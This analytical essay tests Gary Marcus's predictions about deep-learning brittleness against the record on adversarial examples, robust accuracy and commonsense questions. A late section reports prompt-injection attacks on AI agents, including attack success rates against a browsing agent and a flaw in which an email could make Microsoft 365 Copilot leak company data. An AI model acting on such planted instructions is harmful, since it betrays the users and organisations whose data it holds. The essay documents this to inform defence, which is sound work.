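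The problem is worse for photographs. If the features are the brightness levels of individual pixels, then in a collection of a million pictures almost every pixel has taken almost every level. Read literally, the 1998 definition therefore puts nearly any new photograph inside the training space, including one of an overturned school bus. The bus falls outside only if we describe pictures by other features, such as which way up the vehicle is. That is a sensible feature to use, but the forecast then depends mostly on the choice of features, which the 1998 definition does not specify.

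Marcus (2003) presented the copying problem again, with four digits, in *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001. Marcus recalled in 2018 that he had also conjectured in the book that simple recurrent networks would have trouble extending nested structure to various kinds of unfamiliar sentence. A nested sentence holds one clause inside another, as in "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record". In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether such pessimism still held for more modern recurrent networks. They reported that the networks did well when test and training differed only a little, but would "fail spectacularly" when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically.

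This forecast deserves more credit than most of what Marcus claims for himself, because other researchers tested it sixteen years after he wrote it down, on newer networks than the ones he had named. It correctly predicted one kind of brittleness, the failure to extend a rule, but did not cover what happens when someone alters a few pixels.

### The New Yorker passage of November 2012

Marcus published his first well-known comment on deep learning in The New Yorker on November 25, 2012, about a year before the paper on fooling. He is presumably happy to be judged on one passage from it, since he has quoted that passage at least twice. He quoted it in the 2018 critique as "a measure of progress" and again in his Nautilus essay, where he called its resemblance to Bengio's later views eerie.

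The passage contains four complaints about deep learning. It lacked ways of representing causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. It was "likely to face challenges" in acquiring abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". It had no obvious way of performing logical inferences, and it was still a long way from integrating abstract knowledge, such as what objects are for. The passage does not discuss inputs that fool a network, whether altered deliberately or not.

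One phrase, "identical to", connects the passage to the earlier work because it names the relation in the copying experiment. A reader who knew the 1998 paper could have worked out what sort of test Marcus had in mind, but someone who had read only the New Yorker piece could hardly have done so. Three of the four complaints describe the systems of 2012. Only the second, that they were "likely to face challenges", is about the future, and it would fit nearly any later history, including one in which researchers dealt with the challenges.

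In this passage, Marcus did not predict that programs could be fooled. Some of these errors may well follow from his fourth complaint, the lack of abstract knowledge, since a program that knew what refrigerators are for would not mistake a street sign for one. But many things could follow from that lack, and a forecaster gets credit only for the consequences he draws beforehand.

### Fooling as a reported fact

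Marcus (2016) gave a real example of brittleness in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, a talk that Edge published on May 4, 2016. A Google captioning system had described a street sign with some stickers on it as a refrigerator full of food. "It's very easy to break these systems," Marcus said, explaining that they are right where they have plenty of data and fail where they have little. By the same reasoning, he said, a driverless car trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might not cope with New York, and nobody could say what it would do in Iraq.

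Marcus came close to setting a deadline in the talk. He said that if assistants and cars worked a lot better in ten years but people still couldn't trust them, people "might give up again" and the field might enter another AI winter, a period in which interest and money dry up. The ten years ended in May 2026. But he was describing how people might react if the systems were still unreliable by then, without predicting that they would be. Elsewhere in the talk he said that all these problems could be solved eventually and that they might take ten years or fifty, which few people working in AI in 2016 would have disputed.

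Marcus gave a number for when machines might reach general intelligence, but not for how easily networks would be fooled. He said robots would not be as clever as HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, for "at least thirty or fifty years or something like that". That means 2046 at the earliest, and people could check the forecast if they agreed on how clever HAL was.

Marcus's 2018 critique, *Deep Learning*, has the fullest discussion of how networks can be fooled. In a short section headed "its answers often cannot be fully trusted", he listed yellow-and-black stripes that one network classified as school buses, a 3D-printed turtle that another classified as a rifle, and a British police system that had trouble telling nudes from sand dunes, along with the stop signs and the refrigerator. He wrote that Christian Szegedy and colleagues had "perhaps first noted" the weakness in 2013, and that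 four years later, "despite much active research, no robust solution has been found."

That sentence was a fair summary of the field in January 2018, but it doesn't predict when, or whether, the problem will be solved. The paper's headings don't either. Nine of the ten begin with some version of "Deep learning thus far", the exception being the complaint that deep learning presumes a largely stable world. "Thus far" is scrupulous because it admits that things may change, but it also means that no later improvement can make the heading false.

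In a footnote to the same section, Marcus wrote that the predecessors of deep learning had "similar problems", and gave as the example "membled", a network's past tense of "mail". The similarity is loose: in both cases a network handles most inputs well but produces nonsense for one that seems no harder. An adversarial image is a picture that the network labeled correctly before it was altered, whereas "mail" is an ordinary English verb that nobody had altered. Pinker and Prince listed "membled" among several misguided vowel changes, which they attributed to the network's confidence in patterns it had met in only a few verbs. Someone who read their paper in 1988 would have learned to distrust such a network on new verbs, but would have had no particular reason to expect trouble from a photograph of a bus after an invisible change. The footnote is accommodation, though unusually honest, since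 it sits directly beneath the sentence that credits Szegedy.

The critique also restates the theory of the training space in looser terms. In 1998 an input was outside the space if it had a feature value that never occurred in training. In 2018 the space is "a cloud of points" around the examples, and networks break down on cases "further out in the periphery". By 2020 Marcus was writing of what lies "within the training distribution". The later versions are easier to apply to photographs and sentences, which is no doubt why he used them, but they set no exact boundary. With the 1998 definition, a reader could separate even numbers from odd ones before the test and predict which the network would get wrong. With the later versions, the clearest sign that an input was in the periphery is often that the network failed on it.

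The paper makes a few forecasts. It says that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that trouble with nested structure is "likely to emerge" in planning and motor control as well. It also says that systems that predict stock prices stand "a good chance" of ending up like Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Each forecast names a field or indicates how likely the outcome is, but none gives a date, and only the flu comparison suggests what failure would look like.

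Marcus made a bolder claim about common sense. He took some questions from his work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he could tell, deep learning had "little to offer" on such problems. He also asked how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle, and whether a student should major in math or neuroscience, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." He didn't qualify this with "thus far", and anyone can put the questions to a new model and judge the answers. That makes it one of the sentences in the paper most open to refutation, though it is about knowledge and reasoning rather than whether models can be fooled.

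Toward the end he proposed harder goals for the field, such as a program that could watch an arbitrary video and answer open-ended questions about it, or a robot that could assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions. He meant these challenges to push researchers beyond supervised learning. They could also have served as the measures his forecasts lacked, but he did not say whether or when a deep network would meet them.

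Two of the most specific statements in Marcus's critique are quotations from other researchers. François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote a popular software library for neural networks, said in December 2017 that in vision and speech the field had entered "diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". His statement is specific about the applications and the years, but it concerns the pace of progress more than brittleness. The other quotation is from a 2017 paper by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. It mentions "the difficulty that convolutional nets have in generalizing to novel viewpoints". Convolutional networks were then the standard type for images, and a bus on its side is a novel viewpoint. Alcorn and Nguyen published the overturned bus example about a year later, and the quotation is the closest Marcus's paper comes to describing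 that failure in advance.

### A forecast that lasts forever

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus made a forecast about reliability in general, which he called the paper's "strongest, most central claim". He wrote that if AI systems do not reason over detailed internal models of the world, they "will forever resemble GPT-2". He predicted that they would get some things right, but that people wouldn't be able to count on them, particularly when circumstances differ from the training data.

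Marcus gave two examples of what it would mean to resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given a prompt in which someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet picked them up, GPT-2 gave their location as "at my mom's house". Given one in which two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but GPT-2 had not kept track of the facts. Marcus used "internal model" to mean something like the record a video game keeps of where each character is and what it is carrying, which the program updates as things happen.

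Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a widely read essay that general methods that use more computing power eventually work best, and that building human knowledge into a system mostly gets in the way. Marcus answered that the successes Sutton cited came from closed problems such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. He also doubted that giving a model like GPT-2 images and other perceptual input as well as text would be enough to fix the problem.

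Marcus's claim is hard to test because it applies only to systems without an internal model. Only a reliable system without one would refute it. Suppose a much larger version of GPT-2 turned out to be reliable. Sutton's supporters would say that scale had been enough, but Marcus could say that the network must have formed an internal model during training, and his claim would survive. Nobody could settle this by looking at the network's design, although that was possible in 1998, when the design determined whether a network belonged to the class under discussion.

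The claim could still be tested if the two sides agreed in advance on what counts as an internal model. They might require, for example, that researchers find some part of the network's activity that records where the clothes are and changes when the story says somebody has moved them. They would also need a pass mark, because no system or person gets every such question right. Marcus asked for the reliability one would expect of "an ordinary adult", which is reasonable but would take some work to turn into a score.

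The same paper introduces a term very close in meaning to brittleness: "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails in others that look quite similar, "in somewhat unpredictable fashion". This describes GPT-2 well, but as a theory it is weaker than what Marcus offered in 1998, when he could say which numbers a network would get wrong and what it would output instead. If the failures are unpredictable, the forecast is only that some will occur.

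Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), whose statements he graded two years later, is in places even broader. He says deep learning is "at its best when all we need are rough-ready results" and notes that by 2022 not one radiologist had lost a job to it. The first statement is good advice for someone considering the technology, but it has no clear measure. The second does, but it describes the situation in 2022 and isn't a forecast. The number of radiologists in ten years will depend at least as much on demand and regulation as on whether the software is brittle.

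### Reports and forecasts side by side

The table separates texts that report failures from those that commit their author to failures nobody had yet seen.

| Text | Kind | Systems | Failure | Measure | Date or condition | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Argument | Networks without symbols | Grasping one thought but not its relatives | None | None | Researchers who wanted to do without symbols |
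| Pinker and Prince, 1988 | Report | One past-tense network | Bizarre past tenses | 20 of 72 verbs | None | Rumelhart and McClelland |
| Marcus, 1998 | Report and forecast | Feedforward and simple recurrent networks | Not extending a rule | The answer people give | A feature value missing from training | Researchers who wanted to do without rules |
| *The Algebraic Mind*, 2001 | Forecast | Simple recurrent networks | Not extending nested structure | Success on particular kinds of sentence | Unfamiliar sentences | Same as in 1998 |
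| The New Yorker passage, 2012 | Mostly description | Deep learning | Weakness in causation, abstraction and inference | None | None | General enthusiasm |
| Marcus, 2016 | Report with a warning | Deep learning, driverless cars | Failing where data are scarce | Whether people trust the systems | "Ten years from now", for the public's reaction | None |
| Marcus, 2018, on fooling | Report | Deep learning "thus far" | Being fooled | None | None | Andrew Ng |
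| Marcus, 2020 | Forecast | Systems without internal models | Unreliability, especially on unfamiliar input | Sample questions without a pass mark | "Forever", unless systems have internal models | Sutton |

The forecasts from 1998 and 2001 are about extending rules, and the one from 2020 is about reliability in general. None of them is about adversarial examples. On that subject, Marcus reported what others had found and correctly said that nobody had fixed the problem, but he did not predict whether anyone would. A reader of the 2018 paper would surely have expected the weakness to last, because Marcus concluded from the lack of a general solution that researchers should look beyond deep learning, which makes most sense as advice if no solution is coming. But the paper only implies this expectation, and it gives no date or level of accuracy that would have shown it to be wrong.

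Marcus had enough material to make a checkable forecast. His paper reports Jia and Liang's finding that adding a distracting sentence more than halved the average accuracy of reading programs. He could have added that, at the end of 2022, the best such program would still lose at least twenty percentage points of accuracy when someone inserted a sentence of that kind. That forecast would have specified the systems, the failure, the measure and the date. His reply to Andrew Ng, that no healthy person would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle, could have supplied the contrast with people. He later offered Elon Musk a bet with a deadline, which shows that he knew how to write a forecast of this kind.

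The optimists were no more exact. Ng's claim about mental tasks did set a measurable limit of one second, which is better than most of what Marcus offered in reply. But in the wording Marcus quotes, Ng said only that AI could "probably" automate such tasks "either now or in the near future", which makes the claim much less exact.

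## Whether adversarial vulnerability has lasted

Marcus wrote in January 2018 that four years of research had found no robust solution to adversarial examples. Nearly nine years later, nobody has found one. An image classifier trained without a defense still mislabels almost every attacked picture. But on the image set that researchers have studied most, the best defended classifier now labels about 74% of attacked pictures correctly, up from 44% for the best one in 2018. That the weakness has lasted but shrunk favors the skeptics if they expected it only to survive, but not if they expected it to stay as bad as it was, and Marcus did not say in 2018 which he expected.

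### The early demonstrations

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by taking pictures that a network labeled correctly and having a computer search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The network labeled one altered picture of a school bus "ostrich", though a person could see no difference between it and the original.

A year later Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved patterns on a computer, keeping whichever ones a classifier scored most highly. One result was a set of yellow and black stripes that the classifier confidently labeled a school bus. The stripes weren't made by altering a picture of a bus, and few people would mistake them for one, so they show misplaced confidence more than brittleness in the usual sense.

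Some researchers doubted that such tricks would work outside a computer, where the camera angle and lighting keep changing. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that they could, with the 3D-printed turtle. They chose its surface pattern by averaging over many simulated viewpoints, so that a classifier identified it as a rifle from nearly every side. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames. They had trained that classifier for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that any car on the road would have made the same mistake.

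### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training has the best record of any defense. It produced the classifiers that Moayeri and colleagues compared with ordinary ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces the method to a 2014 proposal by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Most later work builds on the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed.

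Researchers usually test adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and frogs. Each pixel has red, green and blue brightness values from 0 to 255. The standard rule lets an attacker change each value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), describes the current record holder. When their training program reaches a picture of a horse, it first adds a little random noise. It then uses back-propagation, which ordinary training applies to the weights, to calculate how the network's error would change if each brightness value rose slightly. The program moves every value by 2 in the direction that increases the error, and it does this ten times. If a value ends up more than 8 from where it started,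 the program puts it back at the limit. A value of 100 that the noise raised to 103 might go to 105, then 107, then 108, and stay there as long as a brighter pixel would still increase the error.

Only now does the program adjust the weights, to make the network more likely to call the altered picture a horse. It attacks the next batch of pictures using the new weights, so the network always practices against its current weaknesses. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

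min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the error. The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value, on a scale where full brightness is 1. Ordinary training minimizes the same average without the attacker's "max" inside it.

By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, the method's ten attack steps per picture make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The network also learns to resist mainly the kind of change it was trained on. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against attacks whose size is measured in a different way.

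### Defenses and the attacks that beat them

In early 2018 adversarial training was one defense among many. Several papers accepted for that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, reported defenses that held up even against an attacker with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues examined nine of these defenses and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients.

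The attack above uses back-propagation to calculate the gradient, which is the direction to move each pixel value to increase the error. A defense can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient gives no direction to move in and the attack stalls. But because the rounded picture looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can round the picture as usual and leave the rounding out when calculating the gradient. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but good enough. Other defenses altered each picture at random, and Athalye and colleagues beat those by averaging the gradient over many random alterations, much as the turtle's designers had averaged over viewpoints.

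"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) completely defeated six of seven defenses that relied on hiding gradients, and partly defeated the seventh. Four of the seven were tested on CIFAR-10, where the new attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Madry's adversarial training, which did not depend on hiding gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

The paper also lists signs that a test of a defense has gone wrong. One is that an attacker who may change a picture without limit still sometimes fails. Such an attacker could replace the horse with a ship, so any failure means the attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker has to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that there isn't one.

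An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense. After 2018, inventors of new defenses knew they should try adaptive attacks themselves, and many did. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took thirteen defenses that their inventors had tested this way and got around all of them. The inventors had presumably tested in good faith, but people who hope a defense works tend to stop attacking it too early.

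By the end of 2020, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, researchers had written more than 2,000 papers on the subject, but it was still unclear which approaches worked. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its organizers agreed that adaptive attacks are valuable but found them too slow and too varied to standardize, so they restricted the kinds of model that could enter. Even so, AutoAttack defeated some published defenses, including two accepted at major conferences for 2019 and 2020 that correctly classified fewer than three in a thousand attacked pictures.

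AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, so RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained beside AutoAttack's own figure. A 2021 defense scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for a related network cut this to 64.20%. In June 2024, MeanSparse scored 75.28%, which would be the record today, but an attack using Athalye and colleagues' 2018 trick for getting past steps that block gradients, such as rounding, reduced this to 73.10%. Defenses have also failed outside image recognition. *Beyond the Board* reports that new adversarial strategies beat Go programs that had been defended against known ones.

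### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The accuracy figures that have held up under these attacks still show a clear improvement. The table lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at several dates, with each model's lowest known accuracy under attack at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Date of model | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0% | 94.78% |
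| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 model is Madry's, whose measured accuracy under attack has fallen from 47% to 44% as attacks have improved. The record rose by 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and by eight between 2020 and 2024. It hasn't changed since. In April 2026 the leaderboard had no entry newer than 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of the leaderboard's models published in July, found none either. Someone may have done better without submitting the result, or researchers may have lost interest because the problem had become so expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model needed 300 million artificial images in addition to the 50,000 real ones that CIFAR-10 provides for training.

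A skeptic who expected adversarial vulnerability to last could have made either of two forecasts in 2018, though nobody made them. A forecast that no classifier would reach 80% on this test by the end of 2025 would have been right, while a forecast that none would reach 60% would have been wrong by 2020.

Only deliberately defended networks show these gains. *CÆNL* (October 2026), a paper on a new training method, tests its networks under attack with the same limit of 8 out of 255. The finished networks classified at most one of 5,000 attacked pictures correctly, even though the method had improved their accuracy on normal pictures. Similarly, the undefended model in the table gets nearly 95% of normal pictures right and none of the attacked ones.

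Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, though how much less depends on the comparison. In Bunzel's benchmark, the best ordinary classifier gets 99.50% of CIFAR-10 right, about six points more than the most robust models, which therefore make roughly thirteen times as many mistakes. But the best ordinary classifier also has a different design. The record holder for robustness is only about one point less accurate than RobustBench's undefended network, which belongs to the same family, though the record holder has the help of a larger network and far more data.

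CIFAR-10 is an easy test, and results elsewhere are worse. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the 38 robust models that Bunzel examined average 32% robust accuracy. The average on ImageNet is 47%, but the attacker there may change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-100.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far the CIFAR-10 record could rise. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted the results to a formula. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it is

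L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the network's error under attack, N the number of adjustable weights and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero but E remains, and the researchers estimated that this leftover error corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting that far by making everything bigger would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is at least a hundred million times what the record model used, and an extrapolation over such a distance could easily be wrong. It does suggest that further progress will have to come from better methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues draw that conclusion themselves.

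To see whether people could do better, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They got about 64% right on average. If people would get all the other test pictures right, human accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. This figure is rough, since it comes from three people who knew the research. It also favors humans in one respect, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, and nobody can run the same search on a person.

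After looking at the human errors, the researchers judged that 727 of the benchmark's 2,629 pictures no longer showed their original subject properly. Some were blurred, and others had been changed by the attack into a recognizable but different animal. If a picture of a horse now looks like a deer to people, a network that calls it a deer isn't brittle in any useful sense. Without these pictures, the record model scores 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The gap between model and human barely changes, from about 16.8 points to 17.0, so the faulty pictures don't explain why networks trail people, though they do explain why 100% is out of reach.

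### What forecasters expected in 2021

Professional forecasters did put numbers and dates on robust accuracy, which made their predictions easy to check. They took part in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched with his research group in August 2021. For each of four tests, they predicted the best result that any AI system would have achieved by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a range of probabilities as well as a single estimate, and each test had a $5,000 prize pool.

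| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (specialized knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only test on which AI did worse than the forecasters expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties advanced slowly. But the forecasters were off by much less than they were on mathematics, and the robustness result, unlike those for MATH and MMLU, fell within the range they had given a 90% chance.

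The forecasters missed by four points in the first year, when they expected some progress and the leaderboard shows none. The 66.6% matches a model from March 2021, five months before the contest began. The 2021 defense that scored 71.28% against AutoAttack would have proved them right if that score had held up. The record passed 70.4% in 2023, perhaps a year later than they had predicted. It had reached 73.71% by the contest's third deadline, in June 2024, and was unchanged at the fourth.

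In the first round of the 2021 forecasts, robustness improved less than forecasters had predicted, as a skeptic would have expected, but mathematical ability improved far more. This difference counts against the idea that one underlying defect holds back everything deep learning does. It is good evidence for the narrower view that making networks more capable does not make them much harder to fool.

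### The contest that never opened

Tests like CIFAR-10's allow only tiny changes to an existing picture, but a real attacker can use any picture. In 2018 a team at Google proposed a contest without that restriction, in which classifiers would have to tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when a picture was unclear. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained that attackers could submit any picture they liked. An attacker would break a defense if human labelers unanimously saw a bicycle and the classifier confidently answered "bird". The team planned to award a large prize to the first defense that survived for 90 days.

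Entrants first faced a warm-up with a few fixed attacks, which altered pixels slightly or, in one case, tried many combinations of rotating and shifting the picture. Google's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results. An ordinary classifier got 1.6% of pictures right under one pixel attack and 4.0% under another. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a defense that set aside the fifth of the pictures it was least sure of, as the rules allowed, and got 100% of the rest right under every attack. The organizers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

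The same notice was still on the page in November 2025, with no winner listed. Apparently nobody won because the main contest never started, so the lack of a winner is no evidence that the task is impossible. The perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of how the main contest would have gone, because the warm-up's attacks were fixed in advance. Since 2018, many defenses have scored high against fixed attacks and then failed once someone designed a new one.

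The warm-up does show how narrow a defense can be. The organizers trained a small network with Madry's adversarial training and tested it on the simpler of the warm-up's two sets of pictures. It correctly labeled all the normal pictures and 19.6% of the pictures altered by one of the pixel attacks, but it failed on every picture when the attacker could rotate and shift the pictures.

### Instructions hidden in text

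Language models have a similar problem in prompt injection, but researchers can't measure it as neatly as they measure attacks on images. An image attack can change each pixel's value by at most 8, while an injected passage can be any length and contain anything. Companies report the share of attempts that succeed, which depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and how hard they tried.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of attempts against a version of its model Claude that operates a web browser, and in 11.2% when special safeguards were added. That November, it reported a rate of around 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a browser test with an attacker that adapted to the model's responses, and said this was still a meaningful risk. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests differed and Anthropic was testing its own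 product.

If the rates are roughly right, a defense can force an attacker to make many more attempts. Assuming attempts are independent, an attacker needs about four on average to succeed once at a 23.6% success rate, nine at 11.2%, and a hundred at 1%. The extra attempts make attacks more expensive and give the defender more chances to notice them. But sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, and a hundred attempts at 1% each still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

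Language models' safeguards have also remained vulnerable to attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined. But it also reported that, for one type of safeguard, the effort required had risen about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

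Officials and companies now say they don't expect a complete fix for prompt injection. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to eliminate the problem. It contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by specifying which part of a message is a command and which is data. A language model has no such firm division because it processes the user's request and the text of a web page as a single stream of words. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

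These statements support the skeptics' view that adversarial vulnerability would last, but they also support the Hacker News commenter who wrote that AI's enthusiasts accept the problem too. The two sides would still differ in their forecasts of how far the success rate of attacks will fall, and by when.

### Whether the attacks matter in practice

A common objection is that real attackers have easier options. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can steal the stop sign instead of computing a pattern of stickers to put on it. The standard tests also assume that the attacker knows every weight in the network, which most companies keep secret. Robustness researchers, however, are interested in more than security. In 2020, RobustBench's organizers explained why small-change attacks were still worth studying by listing six applications, including security, making networks easier to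 interpret, and making them better at learning new tasks.

Keeping a network secret protects it less than it might seem, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Researchers used examples made for other networks to cut the 2021 defense's score from 71% to 64%. The rest of the objection is stronger, and it helps explain why a company might knowingly leave a classifier undefended.

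The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.50% of normal pictures right and presumably almost none of the attacked ones, while the record robust model gets 93.68% and 73.71%. If every mistake is equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice for a company only when more than about 7% of all incoming pictures are attacks, a share few companies could expect. If the alternative is the undefended network on RobustBench's list, the threshold drops to about 1.5%. It drops further when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it would for a system that screens luggage for weapons. Bunzel says more generally that a two-point loss of accuracy might be an acceptable insurance premium, while a ten-point loss could make a model unusable.

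The objection is much less convincing for language models that can read email, browse and act on a user's behalf. An attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the model, not its weights or any mathematics, and the model may have access to things worth stealing. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant. An attacker could have made the assistant leak company data by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. As with the stop sign, researchers found the weakness before any known criminal used it, but this one was in a product people already relied on at work.

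## What became of the failures the skeptics named

Many of the failures that Marcus publicized involved no attacker. GPT-2 gave the wrong location for clothes left at a dry cleaner, an image classifier labeled an overturned school bus a snowplow, and a program that played the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved its paddle. Newer systems get most such cases right, usually after training on far more data. But networks trained on as little data as the old ones still tend to fail, and people keep finding simple new questions that recent language models get wrong.

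### Dry cleaning and frogs

In 2020, Marcus published GPT-2's mistakes about dry cleaning and about frogs on a log. The original GPT-3 also failed the dry-cleaning question, answering "I have a lot of clothes", but the version available in June 2022 named the right place. On the frogs, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered "5" in 2022.

Two rival retests in 2022 put old test questions to a newer version of GPT-3. Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave it nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also gave it six that the original GPT-3 had failed and scored it 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They reran their whole set of 80 questions and found that, by their count, GPT-3's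 success rate had risen from 45% in 2020 to 50%.

Their objection is right, and it matters more because GPT-3's answers were partly random. If nothing had changed and the model had a 45% chance of answering each question correctly, a retest of six past failures would still produce four or more right answers about a quarter of the time. This calculation overstates the role of luck because the questions weren't all equally hard, but six questions are too few to show much. Even with 80 questions, a gain of five percentage points could easily be chance.

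The marking also hid some of the improvement, because Davis and Marcus failed any answer that contained a clear error. In one of their stories, Grace has to give up a dog because Katie is severely allergic to it. GPT-3 sensibly had a friend adopt the dog, but then added that the dog and Katie had "been best friends ever since", so the answer counted as a failure, just as gibberish would have. Davis and Marcus themselves noted that the answers had become much less bizarre. GPT-2 had written that if you break a glass bottle full of toy soldiers, they "will probably follow you in there", whereas GPT-3 wrote that some of them might break.

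Davis and Marcus wrote deliberately hard questions and discarded those that a game built on a version of GPT-3 answered reasonably, so neither percentage measures how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

GPT-4 got all fifteen of Alexander's questions right, according to a LessWrong post, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, though the frogs were not among them. In the comments, readers argued over whether OpenAI had trained the model on the published questions. One pointed out that the blog posts containing the questions printed GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Another reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

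At least one mistake lasted longer. Davis and Marcus had asked GPT-3 what an astronaut on the far side of the Moon sees when she looks toward the Earth during an eclipse. The far side always faces away from the Earth, so she can't see it, but GPT-3 described the Moon's shadow moving across it. Marcus reports in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that Davis found the same confusion in a later model, which Marcus calls GPT-4o-preview. If OpenAI had been patching the critics' examples one at a time, it would probably have fixed this one too.

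### Buses on their sides

When Alcorn, Nguyen and colleagues published their image of the overturned school bus, LeCun compared their pictures of objects in odd positions to Picasso paintings. Marcus replied in his Nautilus essay that some of the pictures were real photographs.

Later classifiers were still less accurate on objects in odd positions. In 2023 Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested 38 networks on computer-generated pictures of objects at unusual angles. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average compared with the same objects upright. Networks trained on more data lost much less accuracy, while the design of the network made little difference. The best network, trained on about 300 million pictures, lost only 14.5%.

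More data also brought large gains on photographs that differ from the training set in other ways. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet with CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million pictures and captions collected from the web. The two were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was much more accurate on several variations of them.

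| Test pictures | Conventional classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network got wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

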